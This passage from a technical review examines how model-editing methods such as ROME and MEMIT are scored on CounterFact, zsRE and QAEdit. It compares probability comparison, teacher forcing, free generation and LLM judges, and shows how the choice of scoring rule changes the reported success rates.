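The limit depended on how surprising the text was to the model, measured as total cross-entropy (the sum of the token losses). For each model, the vector could remove a roughly fixed amount of cross-entropy, and the model reproduced any text that started with less than that. In Llama-3.1-8B, the amounts for books, fan fiction and random words were within 7% of one another, although the number of tokens differed by a factor of two. An answer with one surprising token and nine predictable ones should therefore use little more of the vector's capacity than the surprising token alone.

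A new answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, has a cross-entropy of about 133 bits. That is a third of what one vector removed in Pythia-160M and less than 3% of what one removed in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector's limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation for failures at two, four or ten tokens.

The experiment does not prove that ROME or MEMIT can fit such answers, however, because their vectors work under much tighter conditions.

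- **Size and effort:** MEMIT limits the length of the change and allows 20 or 25 steps. Kuratov and colleagues describe no comparable limit on their vectors, and they note that their optimisation needs far more computation than ordinary compression methods.
- **Position:** Their vector enters below the first layer, so the whole model can process it. An edit enters at a middle layer and has to share the hidden state with everything else the model has gathered about the subject.
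- **Context:** Their vector only has to produce one text in one place. The value vector for Messi has to produce "Inter Miami" after many different openings and in answer to reworded questions. It also has to stay out of the way when somebody asks where he was born, because that question gives the edited layer the same key.
- **Scoring:** With 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, up to 15 of the 1,568 tokens can be wrong. A model that wrote the text unaided might leave it at the first error.

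The context is probably the most important of these differences. Storing a name takes few bits, but the vector also has to make the model produce the name for one relation and no others. The experiments by Kuratov and colleagues did not require this.

Researchers could separate the explanations by fitting value vectors to answers of increasing length and recording the loss on each token before changing any weights. If the losses were high under the usual limits on steps and size but low without them, those limits would be the cause. If the losses were low on the edit prompt but higher on paraphrases, the vector would have enough capacity but depend too much on one wording. If they were low on both and the edited model still gave the wrong answer, the error would have come from writing the vector into the weights.

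## What the CounterFact score measures

The success rates that made ROME and MEMIT well known come mostly from CounterFact. Meng and colleagues built it because earlier tests often used new answers that were already likely under the model, which made editing look easier than it is. For example, zsRE uses true facts, such as the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned. CounterFact uses false statements, so the model usually gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one before the edit. Both the choice of answers and the scoring rule affect what a success rate of 100% means for an answer of several tokens.

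### From ParaRel to an edit request

The facts come from ParaRel, a collection by Elazar and colleagues (2021) that gives several hand-written wordings for each relation. Every subject and answer also has an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each wording is a template with a gap, such as "{} plays the sport of", which becomes a prompt when a subject fills the gap. To make a record, Meng and colleagues started from one ParaRel fact and added the rest in four steps:

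1. They picked one template for the edit prompt and two others as paraphrases.
2. They drew the new answer from a weighted sample of ParaRel's other facts with the same relation.
3. They searched Wikidata for neighbouring subjects and sampled ten prompts about them.
4. They sampled ten hand-written openings from which the model writes a longer text.

One record moves a Turkish university to Scotland.

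| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Original answer | "Ankara" |
| New answer | "Glasgow" |
| Paraphrases | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighbourhood prompts (three of ten) | "TRT Avaz is based in", "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in" and "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" |
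| Generation prompts (one of ten) | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

The full CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects but only 749 different answers, so the same answers recur many times. Each new answer is the real answer for some other subject, so it is the same kind of thing as the answer it replaces. For example, an edit might replace a university's city with another city, or an athlete's sport with another sport.

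A short label can still be ambiguous. One record changes what the musician Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral", which in Wikidata means pastoral music. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes. A score based on the probability of "pastoral" would count this edit as a success.

### Why almost every answer is one token

Park and Jo counted the tokens in 20,877 CounterFact answers. Under the Llama 3 tokenizer, 20,534 of them (98.4%) are one token long and the other 343 are two. The Qwen2.5 tokenizer gives the same totals.

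Meng and colleagues describe no limit on answer length. They took both the original and the new answers from ParaRel, which is most likely why the answers are short. ParaRel may in turn have inherited its short answers from older tests of factual knowledge, in which a masked language model filled in a blank. A masked model predicts one token for each masked position, so a test with a single blank can only use one-token answers. The few exceptions in the count would fit this explanation, because a name that is one token for an older model may be two for Llama 3. But CounterFact's answers also include cities, languages and sports, whose common names are often one token anyway. The counts don't show which explanation is right. Anyone with the data could test the first by recounting the answers with the tokenizer of BERT, a masked model that much of the earlier research used.

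Longer answers hardly affect the total. If an editor failed on all 343 two-token answers and succeeded on all the others, its efficacy would still be 98.4%. Park and Jo made 500 CounterFact edits to LLaDA, the model that fills in masked positions, and checked the text it generated. The edits succeeded for 443 of the 481 one-token answers (92%) but only 11 of the 19 longer ones (58%), for an overall rate of 91%. The 58% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 19 answers, but even a much lower one would barely have changed the overall rate.

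### Efficacy and magnitude

Meng and colleagues define CounterFact's efficacy score as the share of records for which, after the edit prompt,

P(new answer) > P(original answer).

For Gazi University, the edited model only has to assign a higher probability to "Glasgow" than to "Ankara". The generalization score applies the same test to the paraphrases. The specificity score reverses the inequality, so after "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in" the model should still assign a higher probability to "Ankara" than to "Glasgow".

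The efficacy magnitude is the new answer's average lead over the original, calculated as the mean of P(new answer) − P(original answer). Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other methods on GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 records. These included MEND, which uses a separately trained network to predict the weight change, and FT+L, which fine-tunes one layer with a cap on how far each weight can move. All values below are percentages or percentage points.

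| Method | Edit prompt: success | Edit prompt: mean lead | Paraphrases: success | Paraphrases: mean lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 |

The unedited model already passes the test on 22.2% of the records, so an editor that did nothing would score 22.2%. MEND and FT+L have the same efficacy, although their average leads differ by about 20 points. On paraphrases, MEND wins more often, but FT+L has the larger average lead.

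The magnitude also limits how many edits can count as successes without making the new answer the top prediction. The new answer's lead cannot exceed its own probability, so after ROME's edits that probability must average at least 97.9% on the edit prompts. At most 4.2% of the edits can have left it at 50% or less, since any more would pull the average below 97.9%. A token above 50% is always the top prediction, so for one-token answers, ROME's 100% efficacy on the edit prompts would fall only slightly if success required the new answer to be the top prediction.

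The same argument is much weaker for paraphrases. A mean lead of 62.7 points is possible even if the new answer has a probability of 50% or less on almost three quarters of them. The true share is probably lower, but the published averages do not rule out that the new answer was only slightly more probable than the old one in many of the 96.4% of paraphrases where it led.

CounterFact also includes two measures of longer generated text. The consistency score compares the words in the text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new answer is true. The fluency score falls when the text becomes repetitive. Neither measure counts toward the combined score. The consistency score also ignores word order, so it cannot show whether the model wrote a name of several tokens correctly.

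### First token, sum or mean

The inequality P(new answer) > P(original answer) is unambiguous for single tokens. For longer answers, Meng and colleagues do not specify how to calculate the probability. Researchers can score such an answer in at least three ways. If ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th token, the score for an answer of n tokens is

- ℓ₁ under the first-token rule,
- ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ under the sum rule, which ranks answers by their full probability, and
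- (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n under the mean rule.

Under each rule, the answer with the lower loss wins. When both answers are one token, all three rules reduce to comparing ℓ₁, so the choice of rule makes no difference for the great majority of CounterFact records.

Published descriptions of the test do not make clear which rule applies to the others. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind OVERTONE) refers to the average likelihood of the tokens in its main text but multiplies their probabilities in its appendix.

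Park and Jo did use the first-token rule in causal tracing, where they measured the probability of the answer's first token. They kept only facts for which the model's first output token was the full answer, so the other two rules would have given the same result.

The first-token rule fails most clearly for longer answers that start with the same token. Suppose an edit changes a company's headquarters from "New York" to "New Orleans", with each word as one token. Both answers start with "New", so their first-token probabilities are always equal. The edit can never pass the efficacy test, however well it works, and the neighbours can never pass the specificity test.

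The other two rules work for this edit because the shared factor P("New") cancels, leaving a comparison between "Orleans" and "York". However, the result then doesn't measure how likely "New" is. If the edited model gave "New" a probability of 1% and, after "New", gave "Orleans" 60% and "York" 30%, the edit would count as a success even though the model would almost always name some other city.

The sum and the mean of the token losses can disagree about which answer is more likely when the answers differ in length. For example, if a three-token new answer has losses of 3.0, 0.05 and 0.05, and a one-token original has a loss of 1.5, the new answer has the higher sum (3.1) but the lower mean (about 1.03).

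| Rule | New answer | Original answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3.0 | 1.5 | Original |
| Sum | 3.1 | 1.5 | Original |
| Mean | 1.03 | 1.5 | New |

The model gives the original answer a probability of 22% and the whole new answer 4.5%. At the first position, the original has 22% and the first token of the new answer has 5%. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes the original, provided that no third token has more than 22%. The edit still succeeds under the mean rule, because the low losses on the new answer's other two tokens bring down its average.

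This advantage grows with the length of the new answer. Against a one-token original with loss L, a new answer of n tokens has the lower mean loss whenever its total loss is below n × L. With the numbers above, the limit for three tokens is a total loss of 4.5, or a probability of 1.1%. The new answer could therefore have the lower mean loss even if it were 20 times less probable than the original.

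The last tokens of a long name are often easy to predict. Liu and colleagues point out that after "Massachusetts" a model may give "Institute of Technology" a high probability whatever the question was. If the original answer were a one-token name, those later tokens could raise the new answer's mean above the original's. The same effect would lower an editor's score on neighbourhood prompts, where the new answer should score below the original.

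Researchers still have reason to use the mean loss per token, because each additional token adds some loss and the sum therefore puts long answers at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well the model has learned them. The mean corrects for length, but a model makes no such correction when it generates text.

Comparing the summed log-probabilities of two answers does not always predict which one the model will write. Suppose the first token of a new answer has a probability of 40%, the second has a probability of 60% given the first, and a one-token original answer has a probability of 30%. The whole new answer has a probability of 24%, so the original has the higher sum. But a model that always picks the most probable token would write the new answer, because its first token is more probable than the original and its second token is more probable than all the alternatives combined.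 Researchers have to let an edited model generate the answer to find out what it writes.

Such disagreements can affect only a small part of the CounterFact score. About 3% of the pairs contain an answer longer than one token under the Llama 3 tokenizer, assuming original answers are as short as new ones, which is likely because both come from ParaRel. The choice of rule could change the result substantially on a dataset such as KAMEL, where most answers have several tokens.

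### Beating one rival

Even with one-token answers, making the new answer more probable than the original is a weak result. Suppose an edit raises "Glasgow" to 4% and lowers "Ankara" to 3%, while "Istanbul" has 40%. The edit counts as a success, even though the model outputs the wrong city. It would fail the zsRE test because "Glasgow" is not the top prediction.

Liu and colleagues measured how far a comparison score can differ from a strict score, using CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts on unedited models. The comparison score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one. The strict score requires the model to generate exactly the tokens of the original answer.

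| Unedited model | Comparison (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8 | 10.5 |

The gap is 67 to 71 points for all three models. Part of it comes from the strict test, which rejects correct answers worded differently from the recorded one. To separate this effect from the rest of the gap, Liu and colleagues took 2,000 of the prompts and had another language model, GPT-5 nano, judge whether Llama's own response agreed with the recorded answer. The judge found agreement in 51% of cases. Within this group, the comparison score was 97.6% and the strict score was 35.7%, so exact matching missed nearly two thirds of the responses that the judge accepted.

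On the other 49% of prompts, where Llama's response disagreed with the record, the strict score was 0% but the comparison score was still 81.2%. Across all 2,000 prompts, Llama appears to get about 90% of the facts right by comparison, 51% according to the judge and 18% by exact match. The judge can make mistakes too, but going by its figure, the comparison overstates the model's knowledge by nearly 40 points.

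Liu and colleagues attribute the high comparison scores partly to biases unrelated to the question, such as a fluent ending that follows from an answer's first word. Fluent endings cannot explain much in CounterFact, because most of its answers are a single token. Partial knowledge is a more likely cause. A model may link the name AnadoluJet to Turkey but not to the city where the airline has its headquarters. It might answer "Istanbul", which is wrong according to the record, and still assign "Ankara" a much higher probability than "Glasgow".

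These gaps do not apply directly to edited facts. An edit pushes the new answer's probability towards 1 on the edit prompt, whereas nobody has trained the model to give either answer on a neighbourhood prompt. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's mean lead of 97.9 points on the edit prompt leaves little probability for a third answer. A third answer is a greater risk on paraphrases and with weaker edits.

### What the comparison is good for

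The comparison takes little work. A CounterFact record has one edit prompt, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts, so a researcher needs only the probabilities of two short answers after each of 13 prompts. The model does not have to generate any text, and nobody has to list aliases or judge the answers. By contrast, Meng and colleagues had to recruit 15 volunteers to judge longer texts after edits to 50 facts. When choosing which text was more consistent with the new fact, the volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's as FT+L's, which agrees with ROME's large lead over FT+L on paraphrases. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic fluency score did not show.

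The comparison can also detect an edit that is too weak to change the model's output. If the probability of "Glasgow" rises from 0.1% to 4% and overtakes that of "Ankara", the edit has clearly affected the association between the university and its city, even if the model still writes "Istanbul". A test of the generated text would score this edit zero, the same as an edit that had no effect.

This sensitivity suits ROME's purpose. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale editing. They applied it at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and compared the scores. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject, with a peak around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had identified. This experiment needs a measure that distinguishes a weak effect from none, and one-token answers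 make the results easier to interpret because success depends on a single prediction.

The neighbourhood prompts also reveal severe damage. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J reached an efficacy of 100%, but the original answer was then more probable than the new one on only 10.3% of the neighbourhood prompts, down from 83.0% before the edit.

The comparison score can miss smaller side effects. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and lowered λ, the weight on old associations, from 1,500,000 to 150. The comparison score on neighbourhood prompts fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. Over the same range, the share of prompts on which the edited model's top next token matched the unedited model's fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The score reflects little of this change because it compares only two answers. If an edit makes the model switch from "Ankara"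 to "Istanbul" for a neighbour, the score stays the same as long as "Glasgow" remains less likely than "Ankara".

High scores for edits at a layer are indirect evidence that a model stores facts there. Park and Jo compared causal tracing with the success of edits at different layers, judged by generated text. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, another model that fills in masked positions. Edits to Dream worked well in many layers where tracing had found little effect.

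## Scoring the answer the model writes

A CounterFact score shows which of two answers is more probable after an edit, but a user sees only the text that the model writes. Several other scoring rules come closer to testing that text, and they differ in how much help the model gets. Some supply the correct earlier tokens, some cut the output to the length of the new answer, and some let the model write until it stops. In one set of tests described below, the same ROME edits scored 98.5% with the most help and 47.8% with the least.

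### From correct tokens to complete answers

The usual zsRE score for a fact is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The researcher joins the prompt and the whole new answer, runs the model over this text, and checks at each position whether the next answer token is the model's top prediction. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, three correct tokens out of four earn 0.75. This method uses teacher forcing again, for testing instead of fitting, and takes much less computation than generating text.

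With partial credit, an editor could score 75% on four-token answers even if the model never produced a complete answer. Partial credit also raises the scores of unedited models. On zsRE, Pohl and colleagues measured a token score of 0.278 for GPT-J before any edit, although the expected answer appeared in only 6.6% of the texts it generated.

Teacher forcing does not make it easier to get a whole answer right. If the model always writes its most probable token, the text it has written before its first mistake is the same text that teacher forcing would supply, so the first mistake comes at the same position in both tests. Counting only the answers with every token correct would therefore give the same result with or without teacher forcing, given the same prompt and tokenization. Teacher forcing inflates the score only on tokens after the first mistake, because it replaces the wrong token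 with the right one. In free generation, the wrong token stays in the text and, as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, diverts everything that follows.

Exact match in free generation removes the partial credit. The model writes as many tokens as the new answer has, and the edit succeeds only if they are all correct. "The city of Glasgow" fails under this rule when the expected answer is "Glasgow". Park and Jo use a slightly looser version. They cut the text to the longer of the new and original answers, then search it for both, ignoring capitalization, to check whether the new answer has appeared and whether the original is still there.

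The alias matching in MQuAKE and RippleEdits is more lenient, since the answer can appear anywhere in a text of fixed length. Finally, a researcher can let the model write until it produces a stop token, then have a second language model judge whether the complete output answers the question correctly.

An invented example shows how much scores can differ under these rules. Suppose an edit changes where the designer Anna Berg studied from "Royal College of Art" to "Royal Institute of Technology", and each word is one token. After "Anna Berg studied at the", the edited model writes "Royal College of Art, and her brother studied at the Royal Institute of Technology." Under teacher forcing, it predicts "College" instead of "Institute" but gets the other three words of the new answer right. The table compares this output with one that correctly gives the new answer but repeats it three times.

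| Rule | Wrong answer, right name later | Right answer, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, teacher forcing | 0.75 | 1 |
| Share of tokens, free generation cut to four tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact match, free generation cut to four tokens | 0 | 1 |
| String match in the longer text | 1 | 1 |
| Judge reading the complete output | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on its instructions |

In free generation, the wrong answer gets half the tokens right only because both names happen to have "of" in the same position. The string match gives it full marks because the right name appears in a clause about someone else. Giving the model less help therefore does not always lower its score.

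### Four editors under three rules

Pohl and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule changes which editor looks best. They compared MEMIT and LoRA with two methods that leave the weights unchanged: an in-context editor, which puts the new facts before the prompt, and a retrieval editor, which puts only the four most similar facts before it. They used 2,048 examples from each of four datasets (zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits) and made the edits in batches of 16 on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. For the string match, the models wrote 20 tokens. The table gives the results on CounterFact.

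| Editor | GPT-J: comparison | GPT-J: tokens | GPT-J: string match | GPT-2 XL: comparison | GPT-2 XL: tokens | GPT-2 XL: string match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.596 | 0.072 | 0.135 |
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 | 0.779 | 0.205 | 0.313 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.680 | 0.234 | 0.291 |
| In-context | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 | 0.745 | 0.310 | 0.404 |
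| Retrieval | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 | 0.766 | 0.330 | 0.444 |

MEMIT scores highest in both models when the test compares the probabilities of the new and original answers. It ranks last when the test scores the answer token by token, and second to last when the test scores generated text. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT performs worst under both of the last two rules, but in their results LoRA scores lower on generated text.

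The drop from 0.866 to 0.312 does not mean that most of MEMIT's edits failed, because the scores also cover prompts about neighbouring subjects. Even unedited models do far worse on those prompts under strict scoring than by comparison. Before any edit, GPT-J scores 0.614 by comparison and only 0.095 by tokens. The change in ranking is less easily explained by the prompts, because all the editors faced the same ones. MEMIT seems to be better at making the right answer more likely than one rival than at making it the top prediction.

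Teacher forcing cannot explain the reversal, since nearly all CounterFact answers are one token long and there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. The short answers also explain why string match gives higher scores than the token count on this dataset. String match accepts an answer that comes late, while the token count gives almost no partial credit when answers are one token long. On zsRE, where answers are longer, the token count gives the higher scores. MEMIT on GPT-J scored 0.727 by token count and 0.629 by string match.

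Several results look different when compared with the unedited model's score. On MQuAKE, which tests reasoning with edited facts, MEMIT's token score on GPT-J was 0.211, barely above the unedited model's 0.204. By string match, MEMIT scored 0.153, about three times the unedited model's 0.050. On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scored 0.543 by string match, higher than all four editors, but some of the questions test whether a model has kept its old knowledge, and an unedited model cannot fail those.

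Fine-tuning shows a similar gap between ranking an answer and writing it. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the model scored 0.957 on a ranking test of newly taught facts but wrote the taught value in only 19.6% of its generated answers.

### False matches in longer texts

The result of a string match depends on how much text the model writes. For their hand check of 200 examples, Pohl and colleagues generated 64 tokens per prompt and asked raters whether the first answer in the text was correct. They chose 150 of the examples because at least one editor produced a match in the second half of the text but not in the first half. Such late matches are rare in the full datasets, so the sample contains a far higher share of doubtful cases than a typical evaluation.

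One prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and his time as prime minister, then added that he was born in Rome, and the matching algorithm counted this as a success. Another prompt asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries. The model first answered "Lithium", which the algorithm missed because of the capital letter. The algorithm still correctly counted the response as a success, but only because it matched a later mention of lithium salts.

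Very short answers are even riskier. The raters' instructions include the question "Is Julius Hoffman still alive?", with the expected answer "no". GPT-2 XL wrote a confused news story about an ice hockey player found dead at home, which the instructions mark as correct. A plain search for the letters "no" would also match the story, but only because it contains the word "not".

The rate of false matches began to rise once the text was longer than about 30 tokens, which can affect comparisons between editors. On GPT-J, the retrieval editor gained on the in-context editor as the texts grew longer, and the hand check suggests that false matches were the likely cause.

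Pohl and colleagues also compared two language models with the human raters, using texts of 24 tokens. The larger judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, agreed with the raters in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. The string match agreed with them in 88% to 92%, so the larger judge's advantage was small for a sample of this size. The smaller judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, agreed in only 63% to 76%, which shows that a weak judge can be worse than a simple search for the answer.

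### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how edited models perform under the usual rules for evaluating question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For example, the new answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". They used GPT-4 to identify the subject of each question, which ROME needs, and to write a paraphrase. The new answers in QAEdit are true, unlike those in CounterFact. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the questions it had got wrong before the edit, which numbered between 10,213 and 12,715 depending on the model.

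They applied six methods to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model. ROME (in a corrected variant called R-ROME) and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods. The other four are FT-M, MEND, WISE and GRACE, the last two of which store edits outside the original weights. MEND does not run on Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 combinations of method and model.

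The usual editing test gives the model only the question, supplies the earlier answer tokens as the model predicts each next one, stops at the length of the new answer and counts the correct tokens. The stricter test puts the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question. The model then writes freely until it produces a stop token, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker, and GPT-4o-mini judges the result.

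The average over all 17 combinations on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The more widely quoted 38.5% is for Llama-2-7b-chat alone, and it combines very different results. GRACE scored 1.2% and WISE 21.6%, while ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The locate-and-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT, fell from about 94% to 57% on this model.

The loss was smaller on the older datasets than on QAEdit. With Llama-3-8b, ROME fell from 0.999 to 0.877 on CounterFact, from 0.996 to 0.820 on zsRE and from 0.987 to 0.691 on QAEdit. This order is consistent with longer answers losing more, but the datasets differ in many other ways. On CounterFact paraphrases, the stricter test gave higher scores in some cases, with ROME rising from 0.422 to 0.491 and MEMIT from 0.516 to 0.557. A one-token answer earns no partial credit under the usual rule, and the judge can accept an answer that comes a few words late.

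### Changing one rule at a time

Yang and colleagues then changed the rules one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. The table orders their results for ROME and MEMIT so that each row differs from the one above by one change.

| Rule | ROME, question only | MEMIT, question only | ROME, with instruction | MEMIT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of tokens | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
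| Free generation cut to answer length, share of tokens | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Free generation cut to answer length, judge | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Free generation with a natural ending, judge | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

Without the instruction, dropping teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by 1.8 points and MEMIT's by 3.6. Replacing the token count with a judge lowers them by another 1.3 and 4.3 points, mostly by removing partial credit for incomplete or wrong answers. Up to this stage, the model has written only the new answer, and ROME still succeeds in 95% of cases.

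With the instruction added, the same two changes lower scores more, by about 15 points for ROME and about 20 for MEMIT. The edit was fitted to the question alone, so a few extra words in front of it make some tokens less certain, and a mistake on an early token then spoils the rest of the answer. A test that uses the edit prompt word for word would miss most of this loss.

When the model sees only the question, letting the answer end naturally has by far the largest effect. It lowers ROME's score by 47.6 points and MEMIT's by 42.5, which is 94% and 84% of their total losses in those columns. With the instruction, it lowers them by 22.7 and 17.5 points. The instruction lowers every score when the output is stopped at the right length, but raises the score when the model has to stop by itself.

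Yang and colleagues give three examples of what goes wrong after the cut. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answer named Mary Kom, as the edit required, but went on to describe her as a boxer at the Olympics. A third gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then contradicted it. The paper does not report how often each kind of error occurred. The difference matters to a user because a repeated name is clumsy but still correct, while a contradiction leaves the reader with the wrong idea or none. The instructions to the judge treat both as incorrect and use a repeated answer as an example.

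The study's two experiments also gave different results, and the difference is unexplained. Both used the instruction, free generation, a natural ending and the same judge, but ROME scored 0.691 in the main experiment and 0.556 in the controlled one, and MEMIT scored 0.649 and 0.529. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since a random sample of 3,000 questions would hardly ever be off by more than two or three points. The teacher-forced scores of the two experiments agree to within 0.002, so the edits were probably equally good, and the difference must have arisen when the models generated their answers or when the judge read them. Until this is explained, the last row of the table is uncertain by about 13 points.

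### How much of the last fall comes from the edit

A model can ramble even without an edit. Llama-3-8b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than to answer a question and stop. After a bare question, it might write an answer, a second question or a paragraph of commentary. An unedited control would show how often this happens, but the study has none for the natural ending. The test uses only questions the unedited model got wrong, so that model's score doesn't show how it ends a correct answer.

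The study's own figures still give a rough measure of how many correct answers stay correct when the model keeps writing. The measure comes from comparing the score when the model stops on its own with the score when its output is cut to the answer's length. It is rough because the judge may also accept some answers that were wrong when cut short.

| Method | Surviving, question only | Surviving, with instruction |
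|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 20% | 70% |
| ROME | 50% | 71% |
| MEMIT | 52% | 75% |
| WISE | 7% | 22% |

All four methods used the same model, questions and stop tokens. If the base model's habits were the only cause of the lost answers, the survival rates should be similar, but without the instruction they range from 7% to 52%. WISE and FT-M must therefore cause some of the loss themselves. The same conclusion doesn't follow for ROME and MEMIT, because the base model alone could lose half of its answers in this way.

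With the instruction, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT score within five points of one another, although they change the weights quite differently. This suggests a shared cause, which could be the base model or the fact that none of the three methods trains the model to stop after the answer. The judge's rule against repetition would also affect all three.

Results from chat models are mixed. Llama-2-7b-chat was trained to finish its answers, yet ROME and MEMIT scored no better on it than on Llama-3-8b in the main experiment. On the other hand, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, included an unedited model when they made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report these success rates on the edit prompts, in per cent.

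| Editor | With teacher forcing | Exact match without it | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The judge accepted more of the unedited model's answers than exact match did, so the way this model ends its answers did not seriously hurt its score. AlphaEdit, which is closely related to MEMIT, scored 6 points higher with the judge than with exact match, while RLEdit, which learns its weight updates by reinforcement learning, scored 14 points lower. The judge allows different wording but penalizes bad continuations, and these columns show only the net effect of the two.

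The evidence does not support reading the 48-point fall as 48% of ROME's edits failing. More than half of the fall disappears when the prompt asks for an answer. Some of the remaining 23 points would probably occur without an edit, and some come from correct answers that the model repeated. As a control, researchers could easily ask the unedited model the QAEdit questions, keep the answers that are correct at the expected length, and count how many the judge rejects once the model has finished writing.

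When Yang and colleagues make 1,000 edits to one model in sequence, ROME and MEMIT fail under both tests because the model has largely stopped working. ROME's success on Llama-3-8b drops to 0.001 under the strict test and 0.034 under the usual one, and MEMIT scores zero under both. The choice of test still matters for WISE, which scores 0.802 on Llama-2-7b-chat by the usual test after 1,000 edits and 0.195 by the strict one.

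### How later studies score edits

Several later papers adopted free generation. *EtCon* (2025) lets the model write until its stop token and uses a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect". *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses free generation as one of its core measures.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, follow Yang and colleagues most closely, but they also report scores for an unedited model and test every edit with and without a question-answering instruction. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gave the new answer to between 9% and 16% of the questions in WikiBigEdit, a set of recent changes to Wikidata, compared with at most 3% on zsRE and CounterFact. Which method scored highest sometimes depended on the instruction. After 3,000 WikiBigEdit edits, their own method, CrispEdit, scored 77.0 with the instruction and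 28.4 without it, while AlphaEdit scored 72.9 with it and 73.9 without it.

Others still rely on teacher forcing. *KLOD* (2026) uses it for the main results and adds a check with free generation on 500 CounterFact facts, after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, reached an exact match of 99.8% on the edit prompts and 53.0% on paraphrases. But with one-token answers, teacher forcing and free generation test the same prediction, so the check could hardly have given different results from the main ones on the edit prompts.

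Ikram and colleagues tested what appears to be the same fine-tuning method on the same model, dataset and number of edits. They let the model end its output naturally and used a judge to score it. The method scored 61.1 with the instruction and 10.9 without. The two teams may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 89 points between 99.8 and 10.9. Almost all the answers are single tokens, so the gap must come mainly from what the model writes after the answer and how the judge treats it.

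Gu and colleagues object to this kind of judging. They point out that most new answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while the templates for the judge often allow outputs of 512 tokens. They argue that comparing texts of such different lengths biases the judge, but they do not measure the bias. A shorter output limit would reduce it without bringing back the correct length as a hint.

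Gu and colleagues also object that scoring generated text is too lenient. They asked edited models to choose between the new and the original answer in multiple-choice questions. RLEdit's model wrote the new answer exactly in 72.5% of cases but chose it in only 41.9%, not far above the unedited model's 33.7%. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 78.0% and 79.4%. They conclude that editors such as RLEdit change what a model writes without changing what it has stored. The result may also mean only that the edit does not carry over to a new question format, though a user who asks in that format still often gets the old answer.

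Instructions to the judge vary as much as the other rules. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which judges answers from unedited models, accepts a correct answer anywhere in the text. Yang and colleagues' judge rejects an answer if the text later contradicts or repeats it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 for questions that need two steps of reasoning. An output that completes the first step and then drifts off the subject gets 3, and one that gives the edited fact but then retracts it gets 0. This scale separates distracted answers from contradictory ones, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot do.

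### Which scores to report together

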